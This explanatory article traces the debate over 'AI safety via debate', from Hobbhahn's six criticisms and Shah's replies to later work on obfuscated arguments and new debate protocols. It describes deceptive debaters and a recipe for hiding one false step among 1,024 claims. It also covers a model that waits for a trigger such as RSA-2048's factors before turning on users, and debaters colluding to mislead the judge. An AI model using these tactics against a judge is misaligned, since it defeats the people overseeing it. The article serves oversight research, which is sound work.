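# Marius Hobbhahn's "The limits of AI safety via debate": the criticisms, the replies and the later evidence

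## What is AI safety via debate, and what was Hobbhahn's post?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two systems argue over a question in front of a judge, normally a person, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Germany, published a short forum post listing six assumptions that the method seemed to need and arguing that each could fail. Much of the disagreement that followed depended on how the debate game works.

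### The supervision problem

Human feedback can train a system only if the human can tell good work from bad. For some tasks, a person can do the work and the system can copy them. Other tasks are ones people can't do but can still assess. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Hardly anyone could control the joints by hand, but anyone can see whether the backflip succeeded. Training is harder when a person can't assess even a finished and explained answer, such as a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics they have never studied.

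One remedy is to train a second system to point out flaws in the first one's answer. But the person may be unable to tell a real flaw from an invented one, so the criticism also has to be checked for flaws, as does any criticism of it. In debate, two opponents continue this chain of criticism until they reach something the person can check.

Researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Buhl, Pfau, Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute still start from this problem in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They write that once AI systems match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks, people may struggle to judge what the systems do, and human feedback then becomes less effective.

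### The rules of the game

The simplest version runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning.

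The judge also needs an instruction for choosing the winner, and the 2018 paper suggests "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The rules don't require either debater to defend a falsehood. Both can give the true answer and compete over who supports it better. They can also be two copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. Training a model against itself in this way is called self-play, and it is how AlphaZero learned Go and chess. Debate is mainly used during training, where its purpose is to make honest answers win, so once training is over, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

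Whether honest answers win depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that debaters will find it "harder to lie than to refute a lie." They did not say they had proved this, and wrote that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. If it does hold, they hoped that in every equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by departing alone), both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hoped that ordinary training could get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as ones trained with no safety measures. The central claim does not guarantee any of these outcomes.

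### Why a short debate can stand for a huge argument

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can't think of another statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

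The debate leaves out a great deal, including the beaches, the February weather and the whole case for Hawaii. These belong to the argument tree, which contains every claim, supporting subclaim and objection that bears on the question. The tree determines which answer is right, but it is usually far too big to read. If each statement allowed ten sensible replies, a debate of ten statements could unfold in ten billion ways, and the judge would read only one of them.

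One path can be enough because an opponent chose it. Bob wants to win, so he attacks Alice's case where he thinks it is weakest. If he is as capable as she is and his objection still fails, that is evidence that his other objections would probably have failed too, because he would have chosen one of them if it had looked more promising. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, yet an amateur who watches two strong players finish a single game learns something about whether the opening was good. The strength of the evidence depends on the skill of the players, so a weak Bob's failure to find a flaw shows very little.

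The same reasoning explains why debaters can't drop a beaten argument and start another. Suppose Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!" In an ordinary conversation that would be a reasonable change of mind, but in debate she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and she has abandoned Alaska. If debaters could switch arguments, the judge would have to follow them down branch after branch, and the debate would grow back towards the size of the tree. The rule assumes that both debaters have already picked the best arguments available to them, which is reasonable for fully trained players but not for people thinking aloud.

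### A worked case: counting primes

The 2018 paper describes a way to settle by debate how many prime numbers lie below some large limit. To take a small example, there are six primes between 0 and 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many of her seven are in each half of the range, and Bob then picks the half in which he says she is lying. She divides that half in the same way, and the process repeats on smaller and smaller ranges.

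| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her division | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four rounds, Alice claims that 15 is prime. The judge has so far only confirmed sums such as 4 + 3 = 7 and 1 + 2 = 3. The judge now checks one number, finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner.

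Alice could have hidden the error elsewhere, for instance by splitting her seven into 5 and 2, but Bob would then have caught her by going into the lower half. Two true counts cannot add up to a false total, so at least one half must be wrong at every stage. If she had started with six and split it truthfully, every route Bob could take would have ended at a single number that she had right.

Each round halves the range, so a range of 16 numbers takes four rounds and a range of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers takes n. A range of 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, far more than anyone could list, would take 300 rounds of addition and one primality test.

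The outcome depends on Bob's skill, though. If he had picked the lower half in round 1, Alice could have honestly defended her four primes between 0 and 7 and won the debate with a false total. The example is also unusually easy to judge, because the parts of a count add up exactly and anyone can check the last step. Most questions people care about are harder to divide into parts, which is the subject of Hobbhahn's first assumption.

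### The theorem, and what it assumes

Irving and colleagues generalise the example with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can solve the problems in the class called P.

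Now let one debater supply evidence x for H to check. This reaches the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them, as with a completed sudoku. Add an opponent who may reply with y, and Alice wins if she has some x that survives every possible y. In symbols, the answer to the question q is yes when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

where ∃ means "there is some", ∀ means "for every", and 1 is H's verdict for Alice. Every further statement adds another "there is some" or "for every", and with it come harder problems. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE. That class holds all the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one of them.

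So a judge with modest computing power could, in principle, get correct answers to questions far beyond anything it could work out or even check alone. But the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In the prime example, an honest Alice has to know the true count, and for 2<sup>300</sup> numbers the best algorithm that the paper cites would need roughly 2<sup>150</sup> steps (about a 1 followed by 45 zeros), which no machine will ever complete. Bob needs comparable knowledge to choose the right half. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies and did not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE, but they concluded from the theorem that the supervision signal need not be the bottleneck. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) goes further and argues that the study of scalable oversight should centre on learning, which the PSPACE theorem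 does not address. The theorem also assumes that the judge is a program, which does not get tired or favour an answer as a human judge might.

The paper dates from a time when language models could not yet hold a serious argument, and its one machine-learning experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two debater programs that could see the picture each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels to a judge program that could not see it. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it was shown six pixels picked at random, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters picked the six pixels.

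### Hobbhahn's post

*Debate (AI safety technique)*, an index page on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, lists "The limits of AI safety via debate" under 10 May 2022. Hobbhahn was then working on a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning at Tübingen, which he pursued from 2020 to 2023 according to Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. He later founded Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming, in which an AI system knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals. He testified on scheming to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, as he recounts in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026). In his 2022 post, he had already named deception as the biggest problem for debate.

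Hobbhahn wrote the post as his final project for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course in which small groups read and discussed the main ideas in AI safety for some weeks. Debate was on the reading list, and the post came out of an interesting discussion his group had about when it would fail. He estimated that he spent around five hours on the post and asked readers to treat it as "food for thought rather than rigorous research."

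Hobbhahn called debate a promising approach overall and meant his criticism to help the people working on it. His six assumptions concern whether questions break down into checkable parts, whether judges (he calls them "verifiers") are able and fair enough, and whether the truth has the advantage over a simple or deliberate falsehood. Irving and colleagues had already raised several of these worries in a section of their paper headed "Reasons to worry", so the post contributed mainly by stating the problems bluntly enough for someone to answer.

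Hobbhahn's description of the game differs from the general rules in one respect. He presents two debaters who argue for different statements, one for "dog" and one for "cat", as in a demonstration that OpenAI had built around a hidden photograph. That demonstration assigned the sides, so one player had to lie. The general rules don't assign sides, so a debater who knows that the picture shows a cat can say so. A reader who has only the demonstration in mind could easily assume that one debater always has to lie.

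The alignment researcher Rohin Shah answered the post point by point in the comments, and Hobbhahn revised it twice. In the first update, he inserted Shah's objections beneath his own claims and labelled them. He also wrote that he had missed or underplayed two things about the setting. The first was that when the purpose is AI safety, the final judge is someone who cares about getting alignment right, such as an alignment researcher. The second was that debate can find a single line through an exponentially large problem, and here he referred readers to the tree diagram in OpenAI's announcement of 3 May 2018, *AI safety via debate*.

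Hobbhahn added a second update after more discussion. He wrote that he now understood all of Shah's criticisms and that Shah had "mostly persuaded" him that his own criticisms were wrong or much weaker than he had thought. He left the original claims in place for transparency, so the post contains up to three passages on each assumption, written at different times and sometimes contradicting one another. Anyone who quotes only the original passage will often be quoting a claim that Hobbhahn takes back a few lines later.

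## Which six assumptions did Hobbhahn question, and how did Rohin Shah reply?

Hobbhahn thought debate would work well when the judge and the debaters know roughly the same things and are about equally intelligent, and would fail more often as the gap between them grew. As an example of a large gap, he imagined two time travellers debating in front of a random person in 1800. One tries to convince the judge of the statement "Today I played Fortnite" (an online video game), and the other, who knows just as much, argues that it's false. The judge has never seen a light bulb, let alone a computer, and has no obvious way to check that such things could exist. The travellers represent very capable AI systems, and the judge represents us.

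### Breaking a claim into checkable parts

The first assumption was that a claim too big for the judge to check must break down into parts that the judge can check in a reasonable time. Hobbhahn thought that in the Fortnite case you would have to establish that electricity exists, then televisions or computers, then video games and the internet. In another of his examples, the main obstacle is time, because a debater might have to run studies over several generations to settle with confidence how much of a trait comes from nature and how much from nurture.

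Shah replied that nobody has to teach the judge all of this. An argument tree must exist that supports the whole claim using only what a person in 1800 already knows or can easily check, and it might contain 2<sup>1000</sup> claims. But a debate follows only one path down the tree and ends at one small claim. If the opponent attacks electricity, the judge might only have to test whether two balloons rubbed on hair push each other slightly apart. Afterwards the judge still won't understand electricity and may have heard nothing about video games, but will have seen a capable opponent fail to find a flaw in the case for electricity.

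Hobbhahn wasn't satisfied. He wrote that the path might itself be very long and that some claims need several things to be true at once. For example, you must show both that playing Fortnite is possible and that you plausibly did it, while your opponent only has to refute one of these. What stops an opponent who loses on the first point from moving on to the second?

Shah replied that the rule against switching arguments also binds the opponent. The opponent gets only one objection, and loses the debate if they fail to refute the first part and then raise the second. The judge never hears why the second part is true, but the opponent's choice not to challenge it counts as evidence for it. Hobbhahn at first thought Shah meant that only the statement's overall plausibility mattered, however many parts it had. After Shah corrected him, he accepted the argument and withdrew the criticism.

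He may have withdrawn a little too much. In a tree of 2<sup>1000</sup> claims, a path from top to bottom has about 1,000 steps if every claim splits into two, and about 300 if every claim splits into ten. Either path is tiny compared with the tree but still long for a person to follow. Shah thought the Fortnite path needn't be that long, which is plausible for Fortnite but is weak evidence about harder questions.

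The one-objection rule is also awkward when a conclusion depends on many weak pieces of evidence, as in the nature and nurture debate, because refuting one piece shouldn't defeat the whole case. Irving and colleagues had seen this problem and suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They wanted experiments on the idea before anyone relied on it.

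Shah's replies to the post didn't address the generations of missing studies. But in a later forum discussion, he said debate is meant to get the best answer the AI's knowledge allows, which may not be the true one. On that view, if nobody has run the studies, the debaters should say the answer is unknown. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend that admission against an opponent who says the question has an answer.

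### Concepts that people may never understand

Hobbhahn was less sure of his second point, that some concepts may be too hard for people even in principle. He doubted that anyone understood string theory or high-dimensional probability distributions well enough to judge a debate about them with high confidence. Even smart people might be unable to grasp something that a future AI finds obvious, however well the AI explained it.

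Shah didn't believe that a person would still fail to understand a concept after spending a billion years on it and studying every step the AI took to reach it. Hobbhahn asked what use it would be to understand something after the heat death of the universe. Shah replied that the absurd timescale didn't matter. If a person could get there eventually, then there is probably an enormous tree of reasoning that leads to the answer, and debate might reach the same answer without anyone reading the whole tree. He used chess as his example, much as the 2018 paper uses Go.

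Hobbhahn then asked whether you could teach quantum physics to a dog. Shah thought you possibly could in a billion years, if you began with communication, language and logic. But he agreed that debate with dogs as judges would fail, because dogs as they are now fall below what he called the universality threshold. A mind above this threshold can come to understand anything, given enough time and explanation. Shah thought humans were probably above it, but conceded that if they weren't, AI systems would know some things we could never understand. Hobbhahn gave up the objection in principle but still had a practical doubt about problems that would take many generations to explain.

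Neither of them offered direct evidence that humans are above the threshold, and it is hard to see what such evidence would look like. In the later discussion, Shah put less weight on this claim. He wrote that debate needs universality to scale without limit, but that he didn't expect such a large gap between debaters and judges and would want to keep it small by moving up in stages. The commenter bhauth, whom he was answering, objected that people already fail to understand one another across much smaller differences in intelligence. Shah replied that people in ordinary disagreements have nothing like unlimited time and are usually trying to make the other side understand their position, which debate doesn't require. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle how large a gap debate can tolerate.

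### Careless and self-interested judges

Assumptions three and four were that judges mean well and that they are impartial. A judge might want to finish quickly and name a winner without being convinced. Hobbhahn expected this mostly to add noise, which careful experimental design might fix. Peer groups could distort verdicts more systematically, because people hide their confusion from their peers and lean towards answers they feel allowed to give. He wrote that in 2020 a debater who argued that Covid might have leaked from a laboratory would have lost by default in many social groups. Judges also care about money and status, like to see their beliefs confirmed and follow political tribes. If the truth doesn't affect them personally and one answer would benefit them financially or help their party, they may choose that answer, sometimes without noticing why.

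Shah agreed that people should look out for such things but didn't expect them to be especially hard to handle. He asked for a concrete story of how a company using debate would end up with bad feedback. He also distinguished two goals for debate. The one he had in mind was getting an AI system to do what its designer wants, which is already in the designer's interest. The other, getting AI systems to say only true things, would take a cultural shift in what society asks of them.

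Hobbhahn suggested that an AI might say what suits the judge but not the judge's manager, or that a company's leaders and its safety team might want different debaters to win. Shah replied that if the leaders want their AI to deceive them so that it can destroy humanity, technical work won't help and the company needs better leaders. He didn't see why he should care if they merely tolerate some exaggeration.

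Neither of them discussed the intermediate possibility that the leaders sincerely want a safe system and also want to release it this quarter, and that the judges know this. Hobbhahn concluded that people working on AI safety probably have clear incentives and good intentions. He called both assumptions "mostly irrelevant", though he could still imagine human biases distorting some results.

That seems too generous about impartiality. A researcher can badly want the right answer and still favour the one they already believed, so good intentions protect against bribery and laziness better than against bias. Hobbhahn's post originally recommended research on this bias, including whether people can come to accept a truth after strongly believing something false. After talking to Shah, he thought such work suited debate less well than technical research on eliciting latent knowledge, which aims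 to find out what an AI system knows even when its answers don't reveal it. Researchers have since run experiments on biased judges.

### Simple falsehoods

Hobbhahn next questioned the assumption that a true explanation is easier to get across than a simple false one. His examples included the beliefs that rent control solves housing shortages, that tariffs benefit the economy of the country imposing them, and that autocrats act as they do simply because they are evil. Each takes one sentence to state, but seeing what is wrong with it takes some knowledge of economics or history, so a debater who wants to win would pick the simple falsehood. He thought choosing clever judges wouldn't be enough, because even the cleverest people today probably hold many intuitive beliefs that will turn out to be wrong.

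In Shah's view, the opponent can respond without giving the economics lesson, by saying that the explanation is a false simplification and naming one consequence that is plainly wrong. Suppose Alice argues that tariffs make a country richer. Bob might reply that, if so, the country should tax all its imports as heavily as possible, including the steel its own carmakers need. Alice can deny that this follows from what she said, maintain that the heavy tax really would make the country richer, or admit that she was simplifying and argue that the full story leads to the same answer. Otherwise she has to concede. In each case, the debate is now about something narrower than the merits of free trade.

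Hobbhahn accepted this for an ideal judge but doubted that real judges behave so well. Televised debates don't go that way, and even well-intentioned scientists have held on to wrong beliefs for years after someone explained the truth to them. Shah replied that it isn't obvious either way whether judges will decide correctly when they hear a good explanation. Hobbhahn ended up mostly convinced for well-intentioned judges with clear incentives, but less so for the general public. He remained more sceptical than Shah that debate would always end at the most rational answer, and attributed this to their different views of how rational the best human judges are. The exchange contained no evidence that could have settled this.

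### Deception and the flawed-physics example

Hobbhahn worried most about the last assumption, that the AI is not deceptive. Training rewards a debater for convincing the judge, whether or not its claims are true. He asked readers to imagine a professor of theoretical physics who knows them very well. The professor could probably persuade them of almost any claim about physics, true or false.

Shah pointed out that this professor isn't in a debate, where a second professor would know just as much and win by exposing the first. He denied that debate assumes honest AI, since the method is meant to give one system a reason to expose the other's deception. Hobbhahn answered that a system with superhuman intelligence and an accurate model of the judge would do whatever made it win, including deceive. Shah agreed completely, but saw no reason to think that deception would win against an equally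 intelligent opponent who was "waiting to pounce".

His own worry about deception was that a system might behave well until someone showed it the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor, and then turn on its users. Its opponent couldn't find the factors either, so it would have no evidence to show until the damage had begun. Shah thought that letting each debater inspect the other's internal workings could fix this in theory. Irving and colleagues had already proposed this, and expected it to make intentional lies trivial to discover, although not necessarily to refute.

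In Hobbhahn's best example, our physics is fundamentally flawed and both debaters know it. The honest debater has to tell the judge that accepted physics is wrong and establish an unfamiliar theory in its place, while the dishonest one can argue from the textbooks and sound far more plausible. The honest debater wins only if the judge listens long enough to understand the new theory. Hobbhahn feared that people could unintentionally reward dishonesty in this way during training.

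Shah conceded that in a short debate about flawed physics, the incentive is to deceive. More generally, he wrote that debate won't get you the truth wherever its central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, does not hold. But he objected to calling this an assumption that AI is not deceptive, because the central claim is much more specific and, in his view, much more plausible.

This persuaded Hobbhahn, mainly because it changed his picture of what the honest debater has to do. He now thought the debater could keep pointing out where the accepted theory contradicts itself or doesn't fit the facts, and gradually introduce an alternative that removes those contradictions, rather than lay out a whole new physics in its first statement. To refute a lie, it only needs to show a large enough flaw in it. In his second update, Hobbhahn wrote that he and Shah now agreed that if judges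 are well-intentioned, the only real problem for debate is that the central claim might be false. Shah replied that he was glad they had converged.

The agreement covers more than it seems to, because how hard a lie is to refute depends on the judge. A judge who trusts the textbooks may treat every hole as a detail that physicists will sort out later, as the stubborn scientists in Hobbhahn's earlier reply might have done. The length of the path, the judge's grasp of the concepts and the appeal of simple falsehoods all affect how hard it is to lie to that judge. So most of Hobbhahn's worries are still ways the central claim could fail, though they aren't separate assumptions that debate requires. The claim also depends on the opponent being able to find the hole, and in a long argument both debaters may miss the flaw.

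### Judges who don't know the words

A commenter who read the exchange years later thought Hobbhahn had conceded the second assumption too easily. The commenter accepted that when a debater asserts "A and B", the opponent can attack either half and the debate can follow a single line of argument, but objected that this works only if the judge knows what A means. Even if the reasons for a statement can be laid out as a huge tree, its terms may not be quick to explain. Many mathematical concepts, such as "schemes" in algebraic geometry, take a long time to explain to anyone without the background, and a judge may need to understand the concept to appreciate a refutation.

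bhauth later gave Shah a more everyday version. An inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss has never heard of this, and is impressed when the box powers something briefly. Shah proposed breaking your case into the separate claims that energy is never created or destroyed, that electricity is a form of energy, and that the box has no infinite source of it. The inventor must dispute at least one, and the debate can then move to something concrete, such as how often experiments have confirmed the conservation of energy. bhauth asked what happens if the boss wants to know what energy is and nobody can explain it. Shah said he didn't much mind if debate failed there, since he expected judges to be able to learn the debaters' concepts with enough time and explanation.

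The commenter on Hobbhahn's post was more hopeful, suggesting that complicated concepts may usually have simple properties that a person can use without understanding the concept. Irving and colleagues had given an example from category theory, a branch of mathematics. Both debaters agree that the "free functor" from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that she has contradicted herself.

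The trick works only if the words can be manipulated by fixed rules, without regard to their meaning. Irving and colleagues warned that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody knows how to formalise, and that debates about such concepts would be hard to judge. Mathematics may therefore be one of the easier cases, despite its unfamiliar vocabulary. A dispute over whether a company's plan is "reckless" may be harder because, although the word is familiar, there are no agreed rules for using it.

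### Worries from the 2018 paper

The free functor example came from Irving and colleagues' discussion of whether people could follow debates, which covers Hobbhahn's first two assumptions. They also imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can keep only three in mind at a time. They feared that each new statement might swing the judge back to the other side until the end, a problem similar to the one with the short debate about physics. Researchers can at least measure such swings by asking judges for their opinion at several points in the debate. Irving and colleagues also wondered whether some sound arguments might rest on kinds of reasoning that people have not yet worked out. A debater would first have to convince the judge that the reasoning was sound, which might be impossible.

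Irving and colleagues addressed impartiality and simple falsehoods by asking whether any argument could move a judge away from a false statement the judge already believed. They cited research on belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion agrees with what one already thinks. Their possible remedies included taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, and training people to judge. They also thought it might be enough to know which questions people judge badly. The theorem about debate implies that above some level of judging ability, the debaters' own abilities become the main limit, which is similar to Shah's universality threshold. Irving and colleagues left open whether humans reach that level.

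Irving and colleagues acknowledged the risk of deception, writing in a heading that training a superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous!" They considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but decided that this would make matters worse. Nobody can define honesty precisely enough to reward it directly, so the two systems could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. They also discussed an AI that manipulates the judge into doing something dangerous, and proposed keeping each statement short so that manipulation would take many turns, giving the opponent a chance to expose it.

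They didn't discuss judges who vote for their own profit or hide their confusion from colleagues. Hobbhahn added those cases, and by his first update he had called them mostly irrelevant.

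## Can an honest debater find the flaw in a false argument?

Shah's replies to Hobbhahn depend on an opponent who can pick out the false claim at every step. Shah and Hobbhahn argued mostly about whether a judge would follow the debate, and much less about whether the opponent could find the false claim. In December 2020, seventeen months before Hobbhahn's post, Barnes and Christiano had reported in *Debate update* that the honest side often couldn't find it in debates between people.

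### Debates about physics

The debates were about physics questions, including ones on icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easier physics question wrong, so that they would be unlikely to work out the answers alone.

Dishonest debaters first tried simpler tricks, such as dodging questions or making a vague statement and deciding later what it meant. The team wrote new rules against these. Under one rule, called cross-examination, a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of an earlier statement. The copy doesn't know where the debate has gone since, so it can't adjust its meaning to suit. (People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.)

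The team found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. These are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate, even if both know the conclusion is wrong. Only a few steps are false, and there are too many steps to search. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, so the judge has no obvious way to tell the two apart.

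Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will find the false one 10% of the time. If 50 steps were false, the same 100 checks would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it can't fail unless it has many flaws.

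They also gave a recipe for making obfuscated arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, because a true A can't imply a false F, but nobody knows which. She then splits each of the two claims in the same way, using new statements with even chances. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

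### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a hard-to-factor number that Shah later used to explain his own worry about deception. The debaters disagree about whether it has any factors other than 1 and itself. Bob, the honest debater, runs a standard test that shows it does, without finding them, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. Alice picks a number X and claims that there are no such factors below X and none above it.

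Bob knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false, but he can't always tell which. If he could, he would be able to factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range, and he can't factor it. In the prime-counting game he knew the true counts and could choose the right half, but here he has to guess. Alice can also say that Bob's proof must contain a mistake somewhere, although she doesn't know where either.

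Barnes and Christiano call this a "simplistic illustration" and didn't expect RSA-2048 itself to defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that mistakes in his proof would be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find one is stronger evidence for his argument than for Alice's. They thought the arguments in their physics debates were harder to tell apart. But the evidence for this is fairly thin. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically".

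### Why knowing the answer may not help

An expert can know that a conclusion is wrong for reasons that have little to do with the argument for it. Suppose the inventor of the perpetual motion box produces a design with 1,000 energy figures that add up to a surplus. An engineer knows from the conservation of energy that at least one figure is wrong, but not which one to check. If the engineer appeals to the law itself, the inventor can reply that the case for the law is also long and must have a mistake in it.

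Barnes and Christiano were also thinking of knowledge that comes from experience. Unlike the engineer, who can appeal to a law, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may correctly sense that an approach will go wrong but have no argument that a layperson could check. Spelling out the reasons in small steps can produce a long, fragile argument. The team mapped honest arguments as trees, and less than half of each tree already contained around 30 claims. At the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed by at most a few percentage points, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

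This weakens Shah's reply on the first assumption in *The limits of AI safety via debate*, because the reply relied on the opponent choosing the right claim to attack. An opponent who can't tell which of two claims is false has an even chance of choosing correctly at each fork, and so a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false step after ten forks. The opponent would fail 1,023 times out of 1,024 against this false argument and every time against a sound one, so the judge learns almost nothing from a failure.

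Shah's reply still seems right about Fortnite, because a time traveller who understands electricity would usually know which statement about electricity was false. The reply is much less certain to hold for questions where the debaters' knowledge doesn't match the steps of the argument.

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic limits, we can trust debate only on a much smaller class of problems, called MA. For these problems, someone can write out a complete proof of manageable length, and a checker that makes some random choices can verify it. The proof could still be far too long for a person to read, but if the debaters can write it all out, an automated checker could verify it without a complicated debate.

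### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposed a game in which Bob only has to say how likely each claim is, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. The main theorem in this first version had an error, which came from how the paper defined one of its assumptions. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, July 2026) gives the corrected version.

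1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the chances of their being true or false together.
4. If Bob's new probabilities imply a different figure for the main claim, Alice gains when the change is in the direction she predicted and loses when it is in the other direction.
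5. Alice picks one subclaim and the process repeats, with larger rewards in each round.
6. A person judges the final claim, and Alice gains or loses according to whether Bob's last probability was wrong in the direction she predicted.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a starting reward that is larger when Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

To see why obfuscation stops working, suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still maintain that at least one is false. Alice picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, and a person judges whether the subclaim is true. Nine times out of ten it is true and she gains 0.1, but otherwise she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Her average gain is also zero if she says 90% is too high.

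Now suppose that all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, but Bob falsely insists that one of them is wrong. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but his probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1, so Alice earns very little for exposing him. The honest prover therefore needs an assumption called stability. An argument is stable to degree ρ (rho) if errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most ε can change the main conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Here ρ is 10 because all ten subclaims must hold.

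Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more favourable example. In it, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the main claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong for that claim to fail, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

They prove that if an honest Alice can find a stable way to break the question down and answer every subclaim that might arise, she can guarantee herself a minimum average reward, however much computing power Bob has. They also prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computing power can hold her average reward to roughly what her correct answers earn. The second result doesn't require stability, so although an unstable argument may leave the judge without a useful answer, Alice can't expect to gain by using one to defend a falsehood.

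These results hold on average over many questions, so a particular verdict may be wrong. They also show that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train him, because the procedure that constructs him in the proof needs the true answers. The computing limit includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims in each step. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so Alice would have to break claims into only a few parts at a time.

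Irving added in the comments on the 2025 post that the guarantee requires Bob to know what Alice knows. This is reasonable if they are copies of the same model, but he expected the guarantee to fail if Alice was a stronger or very different model.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought it didn't solve the examples from 2020. The difficulty had always been to accept sound arguments while rejecting the false ones that look like them, and nobody had denied that you could reject both. She allowed that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed, and thought later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

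Prover-estimator debate has roughly the opposite strengths to the earlier game. It suits conclusions that depend on many weak pieces of evidence, which the one-objection rule handled awkwardly, and has most trouble with long chains of deduction in which every link must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate the rest. But the judge would still need some way to know that the pieces of evidence were independent, because twenty studies that share one faulty dataset don't make an argument stable.

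### Sensitivity sets the limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler game with a stronger guarantee. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim. He calculates the probability of picking each subclaim from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know which one is false.

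Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim, when in fact a majority don't. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must then be wrong or misreported, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he wins by pointing out that her argument is this fragile.

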